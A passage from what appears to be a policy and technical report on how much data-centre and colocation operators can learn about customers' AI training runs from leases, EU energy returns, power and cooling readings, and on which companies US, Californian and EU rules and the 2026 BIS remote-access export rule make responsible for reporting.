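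When one tenant leases the whole building, the landlord may have no staff inside. The tenant can run its own security, cooling and electrical equipment, and the landlord may see only a utility meter, or not even that if the tenant pays the electricity company directly. The meter shows only total power use, but all of that power goes to the tenant's equipment or the systems that support it. A landlord who can read the meter could therefore be more certain of a 5 MW cluster's total power than the operator of a shared site without separate meters could be, while knowing much less about the people and equipment inside.

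More than one company can also separate a building's owner from the developer of a model running there. Equinix leases some of its data centres from other landlords. Verizon resells Equinix space, and the federal contract allows a customer to buy and pay through an intermediary. If an Equinix customer rents out GPU servers in one of these leased buildings, the building's owner would know Equinix, Equinix would know the customer, and only the customer would know which developer was using the machines.

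Equinix bars federal customers from sublicensing their space without its written consent. This helps it keep track of who occupies a cage, but a customer that rents out time on its servers probably isn't sublicensing the space. Equinix could therefore have an accurate list of everyone allowed to enter without knowing whose model the servers were training.

### Could the records expose restricted chips?

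Officials who enforce export controls may want to know whether a particular building contains NVIDIA's most advanced chips, because the United States restricts which countries and companies can receive them. Investigators would need each chip's model and serial number, and the identity of the company using it. A standard colocation contract does not automatically give the operator any of this information.

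The operator could still help a good deal. Delivery and access records might show when servers arrived, which contractor installed them, and whether the customer later shipped anything out. Serial numbers from an old Smart Hands inventory could be matched to a manufacturer's sales records. Without an inventory, somebody would probably have to look at the machines, and even that might not be enough, since servers with different GPUs can use similar cases.

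Equinix treats a customer's non-public technical information as confidential, but the contract allows disclosure when a law, a court or another government body requires it. Equinix must then try to keep the information confidential where practicable and disclose no more than necessary. Investigators can therefore obtain existing records, but the confidentiality exception doesn't oblige Equinix to create a record of the chips.

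### What the EU's energy returns reveal

The EU regulation mentioned earlier requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power demand to report each year on their electricity, water, server and storage capacity, and network traffic. A colocation operator can measure some of these itself but needs information from its tenants for others.

The Commission anticipated that colocation operators might lack data on servers and storage. For the first two reporting periods, in 2024 and 2025, an operator without that data could report for part of the site and estimate what percentage of the computer-room floor its figures covered. It could also collect figures from tenants through an anonymous internal system. For new equipment, it could extrapolate from servers that accounted for at least 90% of the power demand. For traffic, it could use its own measurements or get figures from customers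 and telecoms companies.

These rules came close to what the industry wanted. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for technology companies, had argued that colocation operators should report only data within their control, and that data from their customers should become mandatory only by 2026. It also warned that energy and traffic figures could help attackers choose strategically important sites.

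Operators returned much better energy data than a truly blind industry could have produced. In the first round, 770 data centres reported, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants wrote for the Commission. Colocation sites made up 54% of those that reported. Nearly all of the 770 supplied the main power figures:

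| Figure | How a colocation operator can obtain it | Usable entries in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used by IT equipment | Its own meters, normally at the backup power supply | 96.3% |
| Installed IT power demand | Ratings of the equipment, or the maximum load the building can support | 93.9% |
| Server and storage capacity | Mostly from tenants | Not assessed |
| Data traffic | From tenants, carriers or its own measurements | Not assessed |

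The percentages cover all types of data centre, so the rate for colocation alone could be lower. They also come only from the 770 sites that took part, about 35% of an estimated 2,199 data centres in the EU, and six countries supplied no usable data. The estimate includes sites under 500 kW, most of which did not have to report, so it cannot be used to work out how many operators broke the rules. Some colocation operators may not have reported at all because they lacked the data.

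The 93.9% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an operator that can't add up the ratings of its tenants' equipment may report the maximum its building can support, which it knows from its own engineering. A site could therefore give a valid answer without identifying any of its tenants' servers.

An entry counted as valid if the operator had filled it in, though some figures also had to be above zero. When the consultants checked whether the figures made sense, they judged 76.8% of the data centres reliable. The lowest pass rate, 68.7% of sites, was for full-load hours, the time the equipment would need to run at full power to use the reported energy. Some sites had reported more than 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year. Operators may have mixed up units or misunderstood the form, so a bad entry doesn't prove that the operator lacked a good meter.

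The figures missing from the last two rows of the table would have been the best test of what operators know about their tenants' equipment. The consultants said they would expect missing data because colocation operators lack access to clients' servers and because confidentiality clauses may prevent them from passing on the figures they do have. In the workshop and survey, participants suggested dropping customer-related measures in some cases because operators couldn't obtain them.

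Even complete returns would contain little information about AI chips. The EU measures server capacity with a standard performance rating, which the consultants warned might not capture the performance of machines with GPUs. A room full of H100 servers could therefore appear much less powerful in the returns than it was.

The annual totals also hide individual jobs. At its maximum draw, the customer's 60-day run would use about 7.5 million kilowatt-hours. That is more than the IT equipment at the median reporting site used in a year, but only about 4% of the annual total at a site with a steady 20 MW load. Under the regulation, operators report one combined figure from all the backup power supplies, with no breakdown by tenant. The European Commission and the national government can see each site's figures but must keep them confidential, and the public gets only national and EU totals.

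Later rounds don't seem to have solved these problems. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that confidentiality concerns compromised the second round, which covered 2024. The Netherlands published its data more openly than any other member state, which exposed continuing problems with quality.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), a draft from March, would remove the requirement to report traffic figures, partly because some of the industry had difficulty reporting them. The energy label the Commission is preparing doesn't need them either.

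Operators may soon have to measure power more closely. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a revised EU draft from July 2026 would require them to measure IT energy at each rack. The March version had required measurement at the units that distribute power to the racks. Member states and the European Parliament still had to approve the July draft when Linklaters wrote. The Commission wants the finer readings for an efficiency label and would still receive only a yearly figure for the whole site. But a colocation operator that now measures only a group of cabinets would have to install meters that could show how much power each of a customer's racks was using.

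## How much can be worked out from power and cooling load alone?

An operator that meters a customer's circuits can estimate how much computing the customer is doing, but only within a range. There is weaker evidence that power can also reveal whether the customer is training a model or using a finished one. Several studies from 2026 suggest it can, but most of them measured single GPUs rather than racks or buildings. There seems to be no evidence that anyone can identify a particular model from a building's power load.

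### From megawatts to chips

To estimate the size of a cluster, the operator divides the measured load by the power each GPU needs, including its share of the server's processors, fans and network cards. At NVIDIA's maximum of 10.2 kW for an eight-H100 server, a load of 5.2 MW comes to 512 servers. This is correct for the 4,096-GPU run only because the operator guessed the right type of server and assumed it was running at full power.

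Meta's engineers have published planning figures for a 150 MW site with about 83,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 GPUs. The figures, from Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, show how much the estimate depends on the equipment:

| Equipment behind a 5.2 MW load | Power per GPU, with its share of the server | Number of GPUs | Training speed (4,096 H100s = 1) |
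|---|---|---|---|
| H100, NVIDIA's maximum | 1.28 kW | 4,096 | 1 |
| H100, Meta's planning figure | 1.11 kW | About 4,700 | 1.2 |
| GB200 limited to 960 watts | 1.38 kW | About 3,800 | 2.2 |
| GB200 at its full 1,200 watts | 1.56 kW | About 3,300 | 2.0 |

The last column relies on Meta's projection that a GB200 trains models 2.4 to 2.5 times as fast as an H100. An operator that mistook GB200s for H100s would overestimate the number of chips and underestimate the amount of computing by about half.

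The highest compute ceiling for 4,096 H100s over 60 days was 8.4 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold. But an operator that knows only the load has to allow for the possibility that the chips are GB200s. If the GB200's advantage over the H100 is about as large in advertised peak speed as in training speed, the ceiling rises to roughly 1.9 × 10^26, and the operator cannot rule out a run above the threshold.

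The owner of the GPUs can also change how much power they use. Meta projected that lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by only 5%. It therefore planned for 960 watts, which let it fit more GPUs into the same building, and raised the limit to 1,020 watts after testing the finished racks. A colocation operator wouldn't know which limit its customer had chosen.

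An operator also can't tell from a single reading how busy the equipment is. A load of 5.2 MW could come from 512 servers at full power or from a much larger cluster that is partly idle. Monitoring the load for several weeks helps narrow this down, because the highest load gives a minimum size for the cluster and the average gives a better idea of how much work it did.

The estimate is even less precise if the operator can read only the building's main meter. For each 3 MW switchboard, Meta planned 2.7 MW for computing equipment and 0.3 MW for cooling and other mechanical systems. Some of the 2.7 MW goes to network switches, storage and ordinary servers. If a building's main meter showed 5.2 MW, its GPU racks might be drawing only 3.5 to 4 MW. The share also changes with the weather. At Meta's site, cooling used more power in summer and briefly exceeded the planned amount.

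### From energy to operations

Even an operator that knew the exact chip and its power draw couldn't work out very precisely how many operations the chip had performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham multiplied matrices in 60 different ways on an NVIDIA A100 and found that the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a roughly 25-fold range (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026).

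Most of the difference came from the number format, since an 8-bit calculation switches far fewer transistors than a 32-bit one. The values of the numbers also mattered, with zeros taking about half as much energy to multiply as numbers chosen to switch as many transistors as possible. Whether the GPU fetched its data from nearby or more distant memory made a difference of only 4%. Among 16-bit calculations, energy per operation varied by a factor of two. Large training runs mostly use 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so the practical uncertainty should be much smaller than a factor of 25.

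Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how much undeclared computing a perfect power meter could miss if the customer had declared the rest of its work. Their worst-case bound was 1.16 times what the GPU could have done over the whole period in the declared number format, and it can exceed 1 because the undeclared work might use a faster format. The bound fell to 0.059 in the most favourable case, where the inspector could, among other things, rerun the declared work under the same conditions. A power reading is therefore much more useful to someone who also has a description of the job, which a managed training service has and a colocation operator normally doesn't.

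Power draw is still a good way to rule out small customers. By the calculation for leased servers, about 38,000 H100s running at 34% of peak speed would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. Their servers would draw up to 48 MW, while GB200 racks with the same training speed would need about 22 MW. A customer that drew 500 kW for 90 days couldn't have reached 10^26 operations with either chip, since even the most cautious assumptions give about 2.7 × 10^25. An operator could rule out most of its tenants this way, but it would need other information about the few that draw tens of megawatts.

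### Why training makes the load pulse

The GPUs in a large training run all calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results. Calculating takes much more power than exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power load rises and falls with each cycle. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes this pattern in jobs that use tens of thousands of GPUs.

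A single GPU's power draw can look like a square wave, jumping repeatedly between high and low. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that these waves add up across servers, so the same pattern appears in the rack, the data centre and the grid connection. At the scale of Oracle's cloud, the swings can reach tens or even hundreds of megawatts. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that power can also fall from peak to idle within milliseconds when a job stops or saves a copy of the model.

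Some sites briefly draw more power than they were built for. Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive, said a 1-gigawatt site may use 1.5 gigawatts for a split second, according to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026). He has a commercial interest in the problem because his company makes equipment for managing such fluctuations, but Oracle's figures also point to very large swings.

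A service that answers users' requests has a less regular load. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how its GPUs switch quickly between reading prompts, generating answers and waiting. Reading a prompt involves heavy calculation, so it draws more power than generating an answer. Requests arrive at different times and vary in length, so one group of GPUs may be reading while another is generating or idle, and the rises and falls in their power use partly cancel out.

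*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models power as dropping by about 30% while GPUs exchange results, a figure taken from published measurements. If 512 servers drawing 10.2 kW each dropped by 30% together, their combined load would fall by about 1.6 MW at every training step. If they varied by the same amount independently, the combined load would typically vary by only about 70 kW, because the combined variation would grow with the square root of the number of servers.

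A regular pulse in power draw is good evidence that many GPUs are working together, but weaker evidence that they are training a model, because some other workloads have one too. A customer might run a trained model over millions of stored documents in equal batches, or use a group of servers only for processing prompts. Scientific programs can also repeat a cycle of calculation and communication.

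### Recognising training from a single GPU

Researchers were using power measurements to recognise jobs on supercomputers before today's large language models existed, for example in Copos and Peisert's *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) and a 2021 study by Köhler and colleagues. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, accepts that power signatures identify workloads on such machines, but points out that the researchers assumed nobody was trying to hide anything.

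Some of the high accuracy figures for recognising AI workloads depend on more than power data. Classifiers trained on a dataset from MIT's Supercloud system recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the classifiers used power consumption, network traffic, and how busy each accelerator's cores and memory were. A colocation operator normally has no access to the core and memory measurements, so it couldn't expect the same accuracy.

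In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) also used data from inside the server. Once a second, they recorded nine readings from the GPU's management software, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. In 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook about 3% of the other work for training. Accuracy generally stayed above 90% when they trained the classifier on one data-centre GPU and tested it on another, but was often below 50% when they trained it on consumer graphics cards and tested it on data-centre GPUs. An operator would therefore need examples from hardware similar to its customers'.

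Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested power more directly in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data.

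The classifier used only the variation in the current, not its amount. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the GPU updated the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units have less to do. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it has no such dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful detail lay below about 20,000 cycles per second, and that taking 256 times fewer readings hardly affected accuracy. The reduced rate is still about 39,000 readings a second, far more than operators' ordinary power monitoring provides.

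Kimpson took a different approach, which needs no examples of training. He recorded the current drawn by one H200 during permitted activity (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle) and built a detector to flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

This method would suit an operator only if the customer's permitted work changed little. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all prompt reading. With a short reference from a single day, it also flagged 29% of the same kind of answer generation on other days. An alarm means only that the GPU is doing undeclared work, which may have nothing to do with AI. The test used a model with only 168 million weights, far smaller than the models that compute thresholds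 are meant to cover.

Accuracy can fall a long way when a customer deliberately disguises its training.

### Moving the meter from the GPU to the building

A colocation operator's meters are further from the GPUs, so each reading covers more equipment. At Meta's site, a rack holds 36 GPUs, and a panel limited to 197.5 kW supplies several racks. Above the panels, each main switchboard can supply about 3 MW, and a whole building uses about 30 MW. The 4,096-GPU run would need about two of these switchboards.

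Ardestani and colleagues found that even when GPUs train in step, their power peaks differ by milliseconds. The brief dips that identified training on a single H200 would therefore tend to merge when a meter measures the combined power of thousands of GPUs.

The slower pulse in power draw from each training step is easier to see at this level, because it comes largely from GPUs waiting for each other. In their study of building meters, Kimpson and colleagues measured the pulse on one busy A100. Because that GPU had no others to exchange results with, the pulse changed its draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

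That study tested whether a meter outside the GPUs could detect the pulse in a whole data centre's load. The pulse of a real training run is irregular, since one slow component can delay every GPU for minutes or hours. The researchers therefore used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. They simulated five minutes of power readings at a time and compared a site dominated by one training run with a site dominated by inference. Each site also ran four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background.

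The method found at least 96% of the training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a large run. It still found every run when the main run's share of the AI load was cut from 90% to 20%. This suggests that a large customer's training run might be detectable on a meter shared with other customers.

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, the operator of a site with no large training run would get about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. A test that combined the results over time raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. These are some of the first error rates for recognising training from power alone. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study had given any.

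All the building-level evidence comes from simulation, because companies keep measurements of whole sites private. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against a real service. If the power draw of real inference rises and falls more regularly than they assumed, the false-alarm rate could be much higher. The method also reacts to other regular loads, including a slow oscillation that an A100's power controller can produce.

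It also searches only for pulses that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. The 70-billion-weight model in the 4,096-GPU run would take just over four seconds per step, or about 0.24 steps a second, so its main pulse would fall just below this range. A detector designed for one typical step time could therefore miss an ordinary training run, though the researchers say that an inspector could search for slower pulses by analysing longer stretches of data.

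### How fast does the meter have to be?

In the simulation, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% when each reading was averaged over a full second, even at 20 readings a second.

Averaging has this effect because a reading that covers a complete cycle includes both the high and the low part. If the power rises and falls *f* times a second and the meter averages over *τ* seconds, the fraction of the swing that remains is:

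*remaining swing = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|*

The table applies this formula to a training step of one second and to the four-second step of the 4,096-GPU run:

| Each reading averages over | Swing left, one-second step | Swing left, four-second step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 98% |
| 1 second | None | 91% |
| 1 minute | At most 0.5% | About 2% or less |
| 15 minutes | At most 0.04% | About 0.15% or less |

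Averaging over 15 minutes would reduce a 1.6 MW swing with a four-second cycle to at most about 2 kW, on a load of more than 5 MW. Readings taken 15 minutes apart also couldn't show the cycle, however precise they were.

Even a company that owns all the equipment may not collect power readings often enough to detect rapid swings. At Meta, each rack's power supply measures power many times a second but averages the results over one second, and the monitoring system collects a value only every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues considered using this system to detect and counteract power swings but found it too slow. The power supplies also consistently overstated the racks' power use. Meta's engineers got estimates closer to the readings from the more accurate panel sensors by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's rack readings instead of the maximum.

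The rack meters in the draft EU rules would not necessarily show whether a customer is training a model, because a meter can provide accurate yearly totals without storing two readings a second.

A slow meter can still show when a job starts, how long it lasts and how steadily it draws power. A meter that records every 15 minutes would take 5,760 readings over the 60-day run. If nearly all of them were close to 5.2 MW, the operator might reasonably suspect training, since the load of a chatbot used mainly in one region should rise and fall every day.

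That reasoning is plausible but can easily mislead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. An operator that knew its customer was an AI company could probably rule those out, but a long batch of inference would still look much like training at this speed.

### Do cooling data add anything?

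Almost all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, so the flow and temperature of the cooling water give an operator a second estimate of the IT load:

*heat removed = water flow × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature*

If the water warms by 10°C as it passes through the equipment, removing 5.2 MW of heat takes about 124 kilograms of water a second. Estimating power from the water's flow and temperature rise is most useful to an operator that has no separate electricity meter for the customer.

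Heat also takes time to reach the sensors. It passes from the chip through metal into the coolant, then travels along the pipes and mixes with heat from other servers. If the cooling loop holds 10 tonnes of water flowing at 124 kilograms a second, the water takes about 80 seconds to go round. An extra 1.6 MW lasting half a second would warm the whole loop by only about 0.02°C. Temperature readings would therefore not show the pulse of each training step, but they would gradually show the start and end of a long job.

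The cooling equipment's electricity use is a less reliable guide. Chillers and fans work harder on a hot afternoon even if the servers' load stays the same, and their controls may respond to temperature with a delay. An operator that sees cooling power rise would need to check the weather before concluding that a customer has started a larger job.

Liquid-cooled GPUs may not appear in an operator's water readings. Meta's GB200 site has no liquid cooling supplied by the building. Each rack of GPUs stands next to two racks that cool its liquid with air, so the heat ends up in the room. A colocation customer could run some of the newest GPUs with similar equipment, and the operator would see a large air-cooling load but no use of the building's water loop.

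### Smoothing the load for the grid

The swings that make training visible also cause problems for electricity suppliers. Power stations can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA, and repeated swings can damage equipment. Grid companies may also begin to limit the size and frequency of these swings. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites work that points to connection rules covering both. Data-centre companies therefore have good reasons to flatten the load even if they aren't trying to hide training.

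The GPU itself can smooth its power draw. NVIDIA describes controls for the GB200 that limit how quickly power changes, keep it above a minimum level and delay its fall when work stops. The meter then records smaller and slower swings.

Meta instead used software that gives the GPUs meaningless calculations whenever the training job leaves them idle, and backs off when the real work needs the same hardware. The extra calculations can draw nearly 800 watts per GB200. Ardestani and colleagues report that the software completely removed the training pulses on a cluster that spanned the whole region and reduced the training job's performance by less than 3%.

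This software also makes energy use a less reliable measure of useful computing. A GPU that is waiting for data from another server may draw nearly as much power as one that is training a model. An operator that counted all of this energy as training would overestimate the size of the run, and couldn't tell by how much without data from inside the server.

Batteries or similar devices can also flatten the load by supplying power while the GPUs calculate and recharging while the GPUs communicate. Jensen and colleagues built such a system for a single rack and tested it on a 10 kW prototype. It needs no changes to the training software and is meant to avoid wasting energy. The prototype handled about as much power as one eight-H100 server uses, so a rack of GB200s would need a considerably larger system.

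Detection depends on how much of the swing remains. In the building-meter simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, removing half of the swing at the pulse's frequency reduced detection by at most 2 percentage points. Removing 90% to 100% of it at around one pulse a second reduced detection to between 45% and 63%. They didn't simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but they expect it to erase the signal from any meter on the grid's side of the storage.

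A meter between the energy storage and the GPUs would still detect the pulse. So would a meter on the storage itself, since the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. This could work if the operator owned the storage and it served a whole row of racks. If the customer put batteries inside its own racks, the meter would have to go there too, and a colocation operator normally has no equipment inside customers' racks.

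Operators can still estimate a cluster's size fairly well after smoothing, because the GPUs still need a large and steady supply. The meter would still show roughly 5 MW for 60 days, but not the regular rises and falls that distinguish one synchronised job from many unrelated ones. Smoothing is likely to be most common at the largest sites, which cause the biggest problems for the grid and are the most likely to train models above a legal threshold.

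### Could the load reveal which model it is?

Researchers have recovered details of a neural network's design from the magnetic field around a GPU, according to Kimpson and colleagues. That requires a sensor close to the chip. A building's meter combines the power draw of thousands of chips and filters out most fast changes, so there is little reason to expect the same detail from it.

The most that a fast building meter could plausibly measure is the length of a training step, and many different models can have the same step length. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, a step takes:

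*step time = 6 × weights × tokens per step ÷ operations the cluster performs per second*

Even if the operator knew the exact number and speed of the GPUs, it could work out only the product of the model's size and the number of tokens per step. A model with 70 billion weights and 16 million tokens per step needs the same number of operations per step as one with 140 billion weights and 8 million tokens, so a step of either would take just over four seconds on the same cluster. Communication delays would make the product uncertain too.

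The load also shows almost nothing about what the model is for. A customer could train one model on medical papers and another of the same design on computer code, with the same number of steps and tokens per step. The two runs would draw nearly the same power for the same length of time. To tell them apart, the operator would need access to the data or the finished models.

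## Do reporting duties fall on the operator that can see?

A law that puts a duty on "the operator" of an AI cluster has to specify which company that is, because several companies are often involved in a large cluster. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a well-documented example. Crusoe, which also rents out its own GPU clusters, built the data centre on a campus owned by the energy company Lancium. Oracle leases the buildings and installs NVIDIA servers in them, and OpenAI uses the servers. In September 2025, OpenAI said that Oracle had begun delivering GB200 racks to Abilene in June and that OpenAI had already started early training and inference there.

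At Abilene, Crusoe is in roughly the position of a colocation operator. It can learn how much power the buildings draw and how much heat they give off. On its own cloud, it can see much more of what customers do. Oracle knows how many GPUs it has installed and for whom, and it could take power and network readings from the hardware it controls. OpenAI has the code, the data and the finished model.

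Another chain of companies makes the developer harder to identify. CoreWeave houses some of its servers in a building in Denton, Texas, run by Core Scientific. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus. Microsoft also sells computing, so a developer could train on CoreWeave's servers under a contract with Microsoft alone. Core Scientific and CoreWeave might then never learn the developer's name.

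Any duty to identify customers has to deal with these intermediaries. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) suggested that operators should, where relevant, investigate companies that sublet the computing power they rent.

### How much frontier computing is rented?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable breakdown of how much frontier computing is rented, leased or self-owned, and the available figures cover only parts of the market. CoreWeave reported more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres at the end of 2024. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China may be renting computing power equal to 670,000 H100s. The brief estimates that this would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60%, which implies that China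 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s without the rented computing.

Some developers, such as Google and Meta, train models on their own hardware. Both are "hyperscalers", the largest cloud and internet companies, and Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at or with such companies. When the developer and the operator are the same company, a report from the operator can't serve as an independent check on the developer. Heim and colleagues still wanted rules to cover internal use, so that a company couldn't avoid them by not counting itself as a customer.

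### The US order of 2023

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

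The duty to report clusters fell on companies that could easily comply. A company that leases out servers knows how many it has and where they are, and can report them without looking at any customer's workload. In colocation, the duty would have fallen on the customer that owned the servers, since the building's operator has no inventory of them.

But the cluster threshold was very high. At 16-bit precision, it takes about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second. At 8-bit precision it takes half as many, and the order didn't specify which precision to use. About 38,000 H100s running at 34% of peak speed can complete a 10^26-operation training run in 90 days. A developer could therefore have trained a reportable model on a rented cluster that the cluster's owner didn't have to report. The government would then have had no report from the operator to compare with the developer's.

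President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Which services did the 2024 proposal cover?

The same order instructed the Commerce Department to write the reporting rule it proposed in January 2024. Besides reporting certain training runs, cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

The proposal applied to US providers of "infrastructure as a service". It defined this as a service that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, on which the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined, including operating systems and applications". The definition expressly included "virtualized" services and "dedicated" ones, in which one customer gets a whole physical machine, so it clearly covered GPU virtual machines and bare-metal servers.

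The definition also included "managed" services, but only in the sense that the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance. That describes CoreWeave's clusters or SageMaker HyperPod better than an ordinary SageMaker job. A customer who brings its own container to SageMaker runs software that Amazon hasn't predefined, but Amazon controls the operating system underneath, so a lawyer could probably argue either side of whether the definition covers it. Fine-tuning interfaces look easier to exclude, because the operator's own code does the training.

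Colocation was probably outside the definition as well, since the customer brings the computing resources and the operator supplies the space and power. The proposal thus clearly covered virtual machines and bare metal, but its application was doubtful for managed platforms, where operators can see the most, and unlikely for colocation, where they can see the least.

A bare-metal operator covered by the rule could identify its customer and calculate a compute ceiling. But its duty to report depended partly on the model's potential for malicious cyber use, which the operator couldn't determine from that ceiling. Even the developer may not know how good its model will be at hacking until after training and testing.

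Heim and colleagues also criticised the scheme's restriction to foreign customers. They wanted operators to keep and check records on US customers whose computing use reached the scale of frontier models.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. Revoking the 2023 order removed the instruction behind the AI reports, but the plan to identify foreign customers rested on an older order from January 2021.

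### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have put duties on anyone who operated a computing cluster. It used the same speed threshold as the 2023 order, 10^20 operations per second. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
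- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records of the internet addresses the customer connected from, with dates and times
- be able to shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

Most of this is ordinary account information. Assessing the customer's intentions is harder, but the operator could start by asking, and the bill didn't require it to inspect code or data. The duties were the same whether the operator sold a managed service, virtual machines or whole servers. In colocation, the owner of the servers would most naturally have counted as the cluster's operator, so the building's operator would have had no duty.

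The phrase "enough computing" is open to some interpretation because it depends on time as well as the number of chips. The customer in the 4,096-GPU example couldn't reach 10^26 operations in 60 days, but could do so in 286 days by running the servers at full 16-bit speed. An operator that rented out the servers with no end date would have to decide when the customer had crossed the threshold.

California's later law, SB 53, puts its duties on developers. The EU's AI Act does the same, requiring the company that provides a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission if training used more than 10^25 operations. Apart from the energy returns, then, a European data-centre operator has little to report about its customers' AI work. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also places its safety duties for the largest models on AI businesses, not on the companies that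 house the servers.

The lower European threshold would also make an operator's help less conclusive. The 4,096-GPU run has a 16-bit compute ceiling of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU threshold. At 40% of peak speed it would use only 8.4 × 10^24, but it would cross the threshold if the GPUs averaged more than about 48%. An operator could rule out the customer having reached 10^26, but couldn't tell from the lease alone whether the developer had to notify the Commission.

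### Why could companies rent chips they weren't allowed to buy?

The newest US duties on data-centre operators come from export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, requires licences to send advanced chips to certain countries and companies, but for many years it didn't treat access over a network the same way. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

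US export rules therefore treated owning chips very differently from renting them. Since 2023, sending advanced chips to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, has required a licence. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement covers these companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia thus needed a licence to receive H100s, but could use H100s remotely in a Malaysian company's data centre without one.

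BIS had closed a small part of this gap in May 2025. Its guidance warned that supplying advanced chips to a foreign cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew both that the cloud company would use them to train models for customers from the embargoed countries and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But neither a chip exporter nor a company that rents out bare-metal servers can normally tell from its own records what a model will be used for.

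Separate advice on preventing illegal resale of chips, issued at the same time, included a warning sign that is much easier to check: a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling or space to run the chips it has ordered. Colocation operators know how much power, cooling and space their buildings have, even if they know very little about the jobs their customers run.

BIS has also offered operators an incentive to disclose more. Under a programme that began in October 2024, it could approve a foreign data centre in advance, so that US companies could ship chips there without a separate licence for each shipment (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The host country had to give assurances about security, and an operator that applied might have to give details of its customers. An operator that didn't want to disclose them could rely on ordinary licences instead.

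### The November 2026 rule

BIS extended its controls to much of the rental market on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS said in its announcement that it wanted to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

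The rule took effect at once, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

#### How much computing is "significant"?

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

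*TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits*

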